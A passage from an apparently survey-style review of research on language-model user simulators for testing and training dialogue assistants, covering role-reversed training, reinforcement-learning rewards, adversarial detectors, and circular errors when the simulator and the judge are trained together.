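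Relying on the classifier alone can be misleading. On WildChat, it rated the evolved personas as human as real people, yet their behaviour score was still far below people's. The classifier was trained to distinguish people from the default simulator, so a persona can pass by differing from that simulator even if it doesn't behave much like a person. Google Research's *ConvApparel* also uses a trained classifier alongside a separate comparison of overall statistics, such as conversation length and how often users reject a recommendation.

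The search also needs human conversations from the same kind of task. For shop and airline tasks, it used the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The personas are therefore based on paid role-players, and a company with a different product would need its own data.

A live study tested whether these personas are useful for training assistants. The researchers trained one version of Gemma 4 on successful conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included evolved personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the version trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes this difference of 6.9 percentage points as a 23% improvement. If each version had about half the chats, the standard error would be about 6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Another language model suggested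 what participants might say next, so their side of the conversation wasn't entirely natural.

### Repairing one message at a time

Even a simulator with a good persona can write a message that makes no sense at that point in the conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a model to check each simulated user's message before the assistant sees it. The model looks for eleven kinds of fault, including repetition and ignoring what the assistant has just written. If it finds one, another call to the same model rewrites the message. The simulated users begin with vague requests. For example, one asks when the "big game" is, and explains that it means a Los Angeles Lakers game in October only if the assistant asks.

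The system rewrote 536 of 1,272 test messages. A separate set of fixed rules found 335 faults in the originals of those 536 messages and 197 in the rewrites, a drop of 41.2%. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, annotators preferred the rewritten message 63.3% of the time. Rewriting helped most when the original message ignored the conversation, repeated itself or failed to move the task forward, but it didn't noticeably improve formulaic wording.

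However, improving a message doesn't always make it more human. Real people also repeat themselves and miss the point, and CoCoEval counts these among the behaviours a simulation should reproduce. A checker that removes them all could make the simulated user even more cooperative. It would be safer to repair only mistakes that invalidate the test, such as inventing an order number or contradicting the brief.

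The repairs also made no clear difference to ratings of whole conversations. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates still depend partly on the simulated user's choices, as well as on the assistant's ability.

### The right ranking with the wrong success rate

Dou and colleagues conclude that profile-based simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation, while Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues warn against trusting simulated success rates. Both views can be right, because a simulator can rank assistants correctly while overstating how often each one succeeds. Such a simulator would help a developer choose between assistants but not decide whether any of them is ready for release.

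SimulatorArena's rank correlations can't show whether scores are too high or too low overall, but the average ratings suggest some leniency. For document creation, people gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 8.82 on average, while the three scored between 9.02 and 9.06 with simulated users. The difference could come from the simulator, the judge or the choice of topics.

It is also unclear how much profiles improve the ranking itself. In tutoring, a basic simulator already ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.97). A profile could hardly improve on that, so its main benefit must be in predicting how well each assistant does at different levels of difficulty.

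A simulator's ranking is reliable only if the behaviour it leaves out would affect all the assistants about equally. Imagine that assistant X is good at asking for missing details and succeeds 80% of the time with any customer. Assistant Y succeeds 88% of the time when customers give all the details at once, but only 60% of the time when they don't. If 90% of simulated customers and 40% of real ones give all the details at once, the results are:

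| | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant Y | 85% | 71% |

The simulator ranks the wrong assistant first, and subtracting the same number of points from both scores wouldn't change the order. A developer can check for this problem by testing both assistants with simulated customers who volunteer everything and with others who only answer the assistant's questions. If the two groups rank the assistants differently, the developer needs data on how often real customers behave each way to choose between them.

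## What does training on real conversations add to a simulated user?

A prompt can only describe how people behave, and models often exaggerate the behavior described or ignore the description. A developer can instead train a model on messages that people sent to chatbots.

Early attempts to train simulated users on real conversations had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues found that one of these models, UserLM-8B, simulated customers poorly. Newer methods are designed to keep its human style while making the simulated user follow a task more reliably.

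### Reversing the roles

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, describe how they made UserLM-8B. An assistant can learn from chatbot logs by predicting the assistant's next message. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles:

1. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat for training and kept other users' conversations for testing.
2. GPT-4o read each whole conversation and summarised what the user wanted, leaving out the details.
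3. They split each conversation into examples. In the first, the model sees only this intent and has to predict the user's opening message. In later ones, it also sees the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, the right answer is a marker that ends the conversation.
4. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the real messages more likely.

The last step minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log πθ(uₜ | I, Hₜ₋₁).

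Here uₜ is the user's real message at turn t, I is the intent, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. πθ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives that message. If training raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the message's contribution to the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7.

A developer can only choose what the simulated user asks for by giving the model an intent, but the intent has to be fairly vague, because the model just repeats a very detailed one.

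Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8B with models prompted to act as users. The human figures come from PRISM, a separate collection of chatbot conversations.

| | People | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 66.1% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Word overlap with the stated intent | 1.7% | 9.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Ending at the right point (F1) | – | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
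| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 90.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 80.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | – | 80.2% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Sticking to the original request | – | 88.7% | 71.0% | 94.7% |

The first row comes from comparing the words in 2,000 opening messages. The second row is meant to show whether a simulator reveals its request gradually, but it is an indirect measure because low overlap can mean that the simulator used its own words or left out part of the request.

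The ending test checks whether the simulator stops where the real user did. Its F1 score combines the share of real endings the simulator predicted with the share of its predicted endings that were correct, and a perfect score is 100. The prompted models almost never stopped at the right point.

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user probably wouldn't know it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, answered about 60% of the time.

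### Do better assistants make better simulators?

Naous and colleagues' results show that better assistants weren't reliably better simulators. This is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests and worse on the other three, and a larger Llama assistant had the same split against a smaller one.

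The researchers got better results when they started training from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to be an assistant. This is further evidence that assistant habits make a model worse at simulating users.

Much newer assistants still sound unlike users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested six prompted models. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed at least one of three automatic tests of naturalness, compared with 50.2% for the much smaller UserLM-8B.

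A more natural simulator may not give a more accurate test. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and programming problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic because UserLM-8B varied its wording and pace more. But UserLM-8B also added demands that weren't part of the task, such as a particular name for a function, far more often than GPT-4o did.

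These experiments had no human readers to judge realism and no real users to show which score was more accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller could check accuracy for customer service because they had Zhou and colleagues' human conversations. UserLM-8B wrote more like a person than a prompted Llama model of about the same size, but it gave a less accurate estimate of the assistant's success rate. The estimate differed from the rate with people by 39 percentage points when UserLM-8B played the customer and by 21 points when the Llama model did.

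### Rewarding the whole conversation

When a simulator is trained to predict the next message, the earlier user messages always come from a real person, but in use they come from the simulator itself. One odd message can lead to a conversation unlike any in the training data. The loss also scores each message separately, so it doesn't measure whether the simulated user ends up making the same decision as the real one.

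Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, address this with reinforcement learning. Their data come from customer service on a mobile app, where businesses try to get users to leave their contact details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each dialogue and scored the user's interest at every turn. The simulator first learns from these dialogues in the usual way, then talks to an assistant and earns a reward for ending with the same level of interest as the matching person. A second reward compares how interest changed along the way:

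R = η · exp[−α(D + β|T* − T|) / T].

T and T* are the lengths of the human and simulated conversations, and D is the difference between their interest scores after the best alignment. The constants α and β control how strict the comparison is, and η lowers the reward if interest hardly changes.

The alignment can match two conversations that reach the same decision at different speeds. Suppose a person's interest goes 1, 1, 2, 3 and the simulated user's goes 1, 2, 3. A turn-by-turn comparison would find two differences. The alignment matches the simulated user's first turn to both of the person's first two, so D is 0 and only the one-turn difference in length lowers the reward.

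In the test conversations, 51.2% of real users left their contact details. The simulator left them 12.2% of the time after learning only to predict messages, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. It also made the same decision as the matching person 79.2% of the time, up from 57.6%.

For each of 500 users, human annotators saw the real conversation and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. They were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 61.8% of the time when the simulator had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and over 98% of the time when general-purpose models simulated the user.

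Chen and colleagues also had people play the user with seven assistants in 100 situations. The assistants' ranking by success rate was almost the same with the simulator as with the role-players, with a correlation of 0.955. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than the realism test, because developers want to compare assistants. But the people were acting, and leaving contact details is a narrow measure of success, since a pushy assistant might do well on it while annoying users.

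### Could the real user have written this?

The same person might reasonably have replied in several ways, so rewarding a simulator for matching the actual reply can be too strict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward replies that are hard to tell from the user's own. An LLM judge sees the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

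r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4 maps to 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all map to 0.67. The cap exists because a reply that seems far more human than the real one has probably exploited a weakness in the judge.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. The table shows how often they chose the simulated one by mistake.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
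|---|---|---|
| Predicting real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for being hard to tell apart | 57% | 50% |

On chatbot conversations, people were already guessing which replies were real before the new reward, which left little room for improvement. The 57% is also a slightly odd success, because it means readers found the simulated replies more convincing than real ones. The simulator may therefore have learned what people expect a user to sound like.

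The test doesn't show whether the simulator can hold a realistic conversation, because readers judged only single replies. The readers also may not have been very good judges, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually identified the real reply at least as well as they did. A difference that readers can't spot may still affect how an assistant responds.

### Staying on task while sounding natural

A simulator can sound human by wandering off the task, as people sometimes do, but then it is useless for testing that task. If it also has to mention every requirement, the easiest way is to list them all in the first message, which few people do. In real conversations, the first message contained 56% of the requirements on average, compared with 70% to 77% for two assistants prompted to play the user.

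Gul and colleagues use a reward that combines both aims:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the requirements that the simulator mentions. Termination gives a small bonus if the simulator stops once it has mentioned them all and a penalty if it stops too soon. Naturalness comes from a separate classifier that distinguishes real users from simulated ones, and the researchers retrain it as the simulator improves.

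They count a conversation as valid if it passes the quality check and the naturalness test, ends properly, and covers at least 80% of the requirements.

| | Coverage | Passes naturalness test | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| New simulator before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| New simulator, UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
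| People | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is a clear improvement on earlier simulators, but most of the gap between simulators and people on complex tasks remains. On tasks with one requirement, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, about the same as for people. On tasks with seven requirements, 13% were valid, compared with 82% for people.

The naturalness test is also lenient, since a conversation passes if any one of three classifiers labels it as real. The strictest classifier, which was trained separately for each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore made the simulator more useful for a given task, but also introduced patterns that a specialised classifier could detect more easily.

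The researchers didn't have people judge naturalness, and they used an LLM judge to measure coverage. A valid conversation may also lead to a different result from a real one. They trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with the same assistant, so the results don't show how it would react to another assistant.

### Learning corrections without retraining the simulator

Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), leaves the model that plays the user unchanged and instead trains a smaller system to write that model's instructions.

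To create the training data, an LLM compares a real user's messages with four simulators' replies in the same conversation, and with other people's conversations. It then writes commands that describe the differences. Some commands counter habits that simulators share, such as excessive politeness, and others describe how this particular person writes or behaves.

CUE learns to turn a conversation into a list of numbers, and that list into commands. To simulate someone new, it generates a list similar to those from real conversations and turns it into commands. These can go into any model's prompt, together with eight examples from the training data.

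The next table compares CUE with a plain prompt by the error in the assistant's success rate, in percentage points.

| Model playing the customer | Plain prompt | CUE, new users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 32 |

CUE helped one model, made almost no difference to another and made the third worse. It did better than most other ways of adding a persona, but it may not beat a plain prompt.

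Classifiers and LLM judges, not people, assessed how human the messages sounded. The success rates are stronger evidence because the comparison uses real conversations, but those conversations involved only one assistant, so they can't show whether CUE would rank several assistants correctly.

### Reacting to an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator trained on conversations between patient users and a helpful assistant may still respond patiently when a new version of the assistant keeps misunderstanding its requests. Google Research collected the ConvApparel dataset to test for this.

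In this dataset, 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations about buying clothes. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, talked about irrelevant trivia and used a weaker search system. After each conversation, participants rated how they had felt at every turn. Their average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

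The researchers then gave simulators only conversations with the good assistant and had the simulators talk to the bad one. One simulator was a Gemini model fine-tuned on the conversations, and another received three similar conversations as examples in its prompt. Both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. According to Google Research, a simulator with only a written prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

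This is good evidence that training on real conversations can teach a simulator how to react, as well as a writing style. However, an LLM judge rated how frustrated the simulated users were. On real conversations, its ratings correlated only weakly with participants' own reports of frustration (Kendall's τ = 0.168), and human readers did no better (0.12). The test therefore shows that the simulated users looked more frustrated to an outside observer, but not that they behaved as frustrated people would.

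The simulators were also easy to detect. A trained classifier gave their conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human, and even a simple one that counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Google Research leaves open how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good assistant. A slightly unusual choice of words may not matter if the assistant responds to it normally.

### When the intent gives away the ending

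ConvApparel's main test covers only one kind of bad assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* explains why trained simulators might fail with others. Many of these simulators learn from a label, such as "frustrated user", that a model wrote after reading the finished conversation. As with SimulatorArena's profiles, the label can reflect the faults of the assistant in that conversation, and the simulator then learns to be frustrated whatever a new assistant does.

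The paper illustrates this with a shop that has two items to recommend. Users buy the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the good item, so it should sell to 80% of users. But if the developer labels half the simulated users "will buy" to match the old logs, and those users follow their labels, the new assistant will still sell to only 50% of them.

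This could affect the role-reversal method too, since GPT-4o wrote the intents from whole conversations. Keeping the intents vague reduces the risk, but an intent might still include something the user wanted only because the old assistant suggested it. TRACER's interest scores carry a similar risk, because Claude had access to the end of each conversation when it scored the early turns.

The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them on four others, one of which was extremely brief.

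| Users talking to the brief assistant | Words per message | Negative sentiment | Refining a request step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% |
| Simulator with a label from the whole conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Same, but also told the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% |
| Simulator that updates the user's state each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| Both changes | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% |

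The third simulator infers the user's mood and aims before each message, using only the conversation so far. This keeps out information from later in the conversation, but the developer can't decide in advance that a user will end up frustrated. The developer can still specify that the user starts out impatient and see whether the assistant worsens the user's mood.

These results are impressive, but they come from automatic measures, and a model trained to imitate the assistants stood in for the real ones. Updating the user's state also worked less well on general chatbot conversations, where people refined their requests 48.4% of the time and the simulator did so only 30.2% of the time.

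### Who is missing from the logs?

A simulator trained on a chatbot's logs learns from the people who used that chatbot, and the researchers' filters narrow this group further. WildChat has users from 192 countries, but Naous and colleagues kept only conversations in English. They point out that their model represents a broad, general audience, and that people who learned English as a second language may phrase requests differently.

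Gul and colleagues started with 3.2 million conversations and kept 199,249, about 6%. Their filters removed, among others, conversations in which the user sent only one message. This makes sense for training a simulator to hold longer conversations, but it also removes everyone who got a useless first answer and left, which may be the reaction a developer most needs to know about.

Frequent users influence the simulated user more than occasional ones because they contribute more conversations. People who find chatbots confusing or don't trust them may hardly appear in the logs. The logs also show people chatting, so they contain little about how a customer behaves when an assistant can change a booking or spend money.

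An average realism score can hide these gaps. A simulator that never behaves like anyone in a group that makes up 2% of the logs can still look realistic for the other 98%. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the assistant was much less successful with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and testing with a simulator that rarely writes like them would do little to reveal this.

Kantharuban and Mueller measured coverage separately from realism on PRISM, whose participants come from 75 countries. By a strict measure of similarity in style, 81% of CUE's conversations were close to a real one, but only 69% of the real conversations were close to one of CUE's, compared with 78% for UserLM-8B. CUE's users were therefore mostly believable, but they represented fewer of the real people than UserLM-8B's did.

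A developer can give more weight to groups that are rare in the logs, but reweighting can't add groups that are missing from them. Those groups' conversations have to come from another source, such as a company's own customers or recruited participants.

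## Can the simulator and the judge be trained together?

The simulators in the previous section learn to write a user's messages, and a separate judge rates the assistant. In a real conversation, the same person does both, and their opinion of an answer affects what they write next. A customer who receives a useless reply may ask for a human agent or leave. This link between opinion and behavior is the main argument for co-training, which means fitting the simulator and the judge jointly or in alternation, so that each affects the other.

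Researchers have described three different designs as training the simulator and the judge together. In the first, a single model both writes the user's messages and rates the assistant. In the second, a simulator learns to fool a model that detects simulated users, while that model learns to detect it. In the third, an automatic loop repeatedly revises both the test conversations and the judge's rubric.

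### One model for both jobs

In 2021, Sun and colleagues proposed predicting a user's satisfaction and next action together. Their pilot study of conversations from a Chinese online shop suggested that the two are linked. When the system misunderstood a request, about 64% of users explained further, 17% switched to a human agent and 10% left. For the full dataset, annotators rated satisfaction at each turn using only the conversation up to that point, without considering what the user wrote next.

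The researchers then trained two separate models. One predicts satisfaction, and the other uses that prediction to choose the type of action the user takes next, but neither writes messages. Predicting satisfaction was hard. On the shop conversations, the best model correctly identified an average of 34% of the turns at each rating, compared with 20% for guessing. In these conversations, 83% of the ratings people gave were 3 out of 5, so the models had few examples of clearly happy or unhappy users. The paper doesn't test the action model without the satisfaction rating, so it doesn't show whether linking the two models makes a simulated user more realistic.

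Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, combine the two jobs in one model that also writes the messages. Before each message, it writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's latest reply:

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) · P(u | z, c)

Here c is the conversation so far, z is the assessment and u is the user's next message. The model writes z first, then writes u based on z. The assessment contains a short first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instructions, a prediction of whether the user will criticise, praise or do neither, and a few words of feedback. In one example, the assistant's code for a browser extension fails. The simulator gives a rating of 1, notes the invalid format and pastes only the error message into the chat.

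The researchers trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. Real users wrote the messages, but WildChat has no ratings, so another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all the assessments. To infer what a user had thought of a reply, it read the conversation up to and including the user's next message.

Two examples in Gemini's instructions show how much guesswork this involves. In one, a user asks for a script that uses a particular tool and gets one that doesn't. The user replies "ok that works" and asks how to run it every night. The assistant gets a 3 for ignoring the instruction, although the user may have been happy with the script. In the other, a user gets the nutritional values of chicken and asks for those of salmon, and the assistant gets a 4. Gemini classified 85% of the user messages as neutral and rated most of the replies before them between 3 and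 5. Most of the training ratings therefore come from messages in which the user expressed no opinion.

The next table shows how well the simulators' ratings correlated with Gemini's ratings on other WildChat conversations and with people's ratings in SimulatorArena. For the comparison with people, the simulators read real conversations and rated every reply. The researchers compared the average of these ratings with the user's own rating of the whole conversation.

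| | Correlation with Gemini's ratings | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.49 | – |

The comparison with people is more important because it uses first-person ratings and tasks that differ from most of the training data. Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the 27B model's gain could be due to chance. The ratings Gemini guessed from people's messages therefore contain some information about how satisfied users are.

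Gemini's 0.49 is its agreement with its own ratings, which it had written after seeing the user's next message. A model that gets closer to Gemini's ratings doesn't necessarily get closer to people's. As the trained models grew from 4B to 27B, their correlation with Gemini rose from 0.39 to 0.45, while their correlation with people stayed at 0.38. Three Qwen models trained in the same way also reached 0.39 to 0.40 with people. Gemini's labels may be limiting all six models' correlation with people, but noise in the human ratings could also explain it.

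It is less clear that doing both jobs makes a model better at either. Adding the assessment raised the 12B simulator's score from 0.77 to 0.86 on a measure that compares ten statistics of the text with those of real messages, but slightly lowered the 27B simulator's score. Adding the assessment also made the simulated users complain less. The 27B simulator complained in 56% of the turns where the real user had, compared with 61% without the assessment.

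The two jobs also conflicted somewhat. A 12B simulator that wrote only a rating before each message matched Gemini's ratings slightly better than one that wrote the full assessment, but its messages were less like people's. Naous and colleagues don't compare their simulators with a judge trained only on the same ratings, so we can't tell whether learning to write messages helps a model to rate.

The clearest benefit is that training an assistant takes less computation. A larger judge model normally scores each of the assistant's replies, and using the 4B simulator's own ratings instead cut the computation by 55%. When Gemini scored the resulting assistants on a separate test, they met about 41% of the requirements with either source of reward. The saving comes from dropping the judge and doesn't require the new training method. An ordinary prompted simulator that also gave ratings saved just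 as much computation, and the assistant trained with it scored almost as well.

### A simulator against a detector

In adversarial training, two models learn by competing. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, used it to make a simulated restaurant customer more varied. A generator chooses the customer's next action, such as stating a price range. A detector, usually called a discriminator, receives actions from real and simulated customers and estimates the probability that each came from a real one. This probability is the generator's reward. As the detector improves during training, the generator has to find new ways to pass as a real customer.

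The detector judges the simulator, not the assistant, so the simulator is rewarded for accepting a terrible recommendation if a real customer would have accepted it. Training the two together is therefore a way to make the simulator more realistic, like the retrained classifier behind UserLM-2.0. Liu and Lane's restaurant system used a similar adversarial setup, but to train the assistant.

The best adversarial simulator predicted real actions less accurately than one trained only to predict them, but its behavior varied more. Keizer and colleagues trained assistants with each simulator and tested them on all the simulators. The assistants trained with the adversarial simulator succeeded 82.9% of the time, and the others succeeded 74.6% of the time. Nearly all of this difference came from tests with an old agenda-based simulator, which could get stuck in endless loops. With the neural simulators,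 the difference was less than one percentage point.

Crowdworkers then held 613 conversations with the assistants. They reported finding a suitable restaurant in 89.2% of conversations with the assistants from adversarial training and 87.6% with those from ordinary training, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated the assistants from adversarial training somewhat higher for understanding them, at 4.93 out of 6 compared with 4.61. But assistants trained with the old agenda-based simulator did about as well as those from adversarial training, with 89.0% and 4.79.

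Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, apply adversarial training to simulated users of mental health support. They report that it restored variety in word choice that ordinary fine-tuning had reduced, and made the simulated users much harder for the detector to recognise. The second result is hard to interpret by itself, since either a convincing simulator or a weak detector could produce it. UserLM-2.0 showed that a simulator can pass one classifier more often while becoming easier for another to detect.

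The more useful result is that the assistant's failure rates with simulated and real users were strongly correlated. A developer could use such a simulator to find out which failures are most common. But the correlation would be just as strong if the simulator missed half the failures of every kind.

### Revising the conversations and the rubric in turn

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CoReflect*, leave the models' weights unchanged and revise their instructions instead. People write the first version of a rubric with six criteria, and each round then works as follows:

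1. A planner writes a turn-by-turn outline for each simulated user, based on a persona and a task.
2. The simulated users follow these outlines in conversations with seven assistants.
3. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on every criterion and gives its reasons.
4. Another model groups the reasons into recurring strengths and faults. It uses them to rewrite the rubric, and the planner uses them to write harder outlines for the next round.

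For example, some assistants put results in a table when the user asked for one, then went back to ordinary text a few turns later. The original rubric covered only formatting in general, but the revised version checks whether an assistant keeps to a structure the user requested earlier.

Three graduate students rated conversations for 40 combinations of persona and task in each of three rounds, to test whether the revisions brought the judge's scores closer to human ratings. The judge's mean absolute error fell from 0.70 to 0.51. Its weighted kappa with the students, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.59. Most of the improvement came in the second round.

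Agreement did improve, but the students used the same revised rubric as the judge. More detailed instructions leave both less room for interpretation, so they should agree more even if the new criteria don't matter to users. A student can easily confirm that the assistant stopped using tables without knowing whether the user minded. The conversations also changed in each round, so the study can't separate the effect of the new rubric from the effect of the new conversations. A better test would be to ask real users how satisfied they were, without any rubric, and check whether scores from the revised rubric predict their answers better than scores from the original.

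The revisions also changed how the assistants compared.

| Assistant | Round 1 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.78 | 4.81 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.71 | 4.68 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.71 | 4.65 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.70 | 4.60 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-Next | 4.70 | 4.55 | −0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.61 | 4.33 | −0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.60 | 4.25 | −0.35 |

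Li and colleagues see the wider spread as evidence that the revised evaluation reveals differences the first version missed. But the loop also uses this spread to decide whether to accept a new rubric, so some increase was to be expected.

Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users and judged the conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the rubric. As assistants, these two models also had the most favourable changes in score. They may be better at long conversations, or the rubric may have come to describe the way Gemini models answer. The students' ratings of each assistant could have helped show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

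### How errors become circular

Suppose Mei Davis asks twice how much the exchange would save, and the assistant ignores the question both times. A real customer might give up, but the simulated customer politely asks again and thanks the assistant at the end. Because the transcript contains no complaint, the judge rates the customer as satisfied. If the developer then trains the simulator on this conversation as an example of a satisfied customer, the next simulated customer will be just as patient, and the judge will again find nothing wrong.

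Agreement between the simulator and the judge can't reveal this error. Suppose real users would be unhappy with 30 out of 100 conversations, but the simulated users complain in only 10, and the judge marks exactly those 10 as failures. The simulator and the judge would agree perfectly, yet the estimated share of unhappy users would be 10% instead of 30%. Running 10,000 conversations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

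Training on more real messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a model that does both jobs, the probability of a message is

P(u | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(u | z, c),

which adds up all the assessments that could have led to it. Real messages provide evidence about this total, but not about the assessments behind it. If the model swapped the labels 3 and 4 everywhere, it would write exactly the same messages with the same probabilities, yet its ratings would be different. Only users' own ratings could show which version was right.

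Naous and colleagues' simulator has some of the features that make circular errors likely. It complains less often than real users, and Gemini usually treated a neutral message as a sign that the answer was acceptable or better. The simulator's correlation with people's ratings shows that the errors are not entirely circular, but it can't show whether the simulator overestimates people's satisfaction.

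In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured a circular error in document search systems rather than dialogue systems. They used an LLM judge to reorder each system's results, then had the same judge score the new order. After the reordering, the judge and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with people's labels.

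The reordering did improve the search results according to people, so the judge provided a useful signal. But once the systems had used that signal, the judge's scores were no longer a fair test of them. Co-training could likewise improve both the simulator and the judge while making their agreement worthless as evidence.

### Keeping the roles apart

Gong and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid such errors by requiring the simulator, the assistant and the judge to come from different model families. Their main results don't follow this rule, as they acknowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro both plays the user and judges the conversation, and because it is also one of the 17 assistants, it has all three roles in some conversations.

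This matters most when measuring whether users reach their goals. After each reply, the simulated user reports its progress, and the conversation ends once it has reported success twice in a row. The same model then judges whether the user really succeeded. With one of the two sets of personas, 16 of the 17 assistants had a success rate of at least 95%. The tasks may have been easy, or the judge may have accepted the simulated user's reports too readily.

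In Gong and colleagues' small rescoring test, the new judge was stricter about empathy, but its average score for meeting the user's goal was only 1.8 points out of 100 below Gemini's. This suggests that the high success rates weren't just Gemini agreeing with itself. However, both judges read the same conversations, so if the simulated user had declared success too early, both would have seen the same misleading evidence. Gong and colleagues plan a human study of 200 conversations, but there are no human ratings yet to check this.

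Using different model families doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Most chat models learn similar habits of politeness, and Dietz and colleagues warn that models from different families may share biases because their training data overlap. The main advantage of separate roles is that a developer can replace one at a time and see what changes. Suppose the average ratings are:

| | Users' own ratings | Judge's ratings |
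|---|---|---|
| Conversations with real users | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Conversations with simulated users | – | 4.2 |

The automatic test overestimates satisfaction by 1.2 points. The judge is 0.4 points too generous even with real users, and replacing them with simulated users adds the other 0.8. A developer who had only the automatic score of 4.2 could not detect either error. The same comparison works for a single model that both simulates users and judges conversations, as long as it can rate real conversations in addition to its own.

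### What fresh human ratings would add

Circular errors don't rule out co-training, but they mean the loop regularly needs new data from people. In each round, the developer could have new people use the current assistant and rate their own conversations, then use their messages to help update the simulator and their ratings to help update the judge. Participants shouldn't see the judge's scores before giving their own, because they may simply accept them.

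The human sample needs to be random, because collecting ratings only where the simulator and the judge disagree would miss the errors they share. In the example with 30% unhappy users, 100 random ratings would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the gap between 10% and 30% would be obvious. Finding smaller errors takes more ratings. For a gap of 5 points to be twice the standard error, the developer would need about 340.

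The developer also needs a separate test set whose people and conversations never influence the simulator, the judge or the rubric. If the developer uses this set to choose the best of several rounds, it is no longer independent, so the final check should use ratings that nobody has looked at.

None of these papers trains both the simulator and the judge on ratings from real users and then tests them on new users. Sun and colleagues used human ratings, but these came from readers, and the resulting models didn't write messages. Naous and colleagues trained on real messages and checked the result against first-person ratings, but a model generated the ratings used in training. Li and colleagues asked people to check the judge, but didn't use their ratings to improve it.

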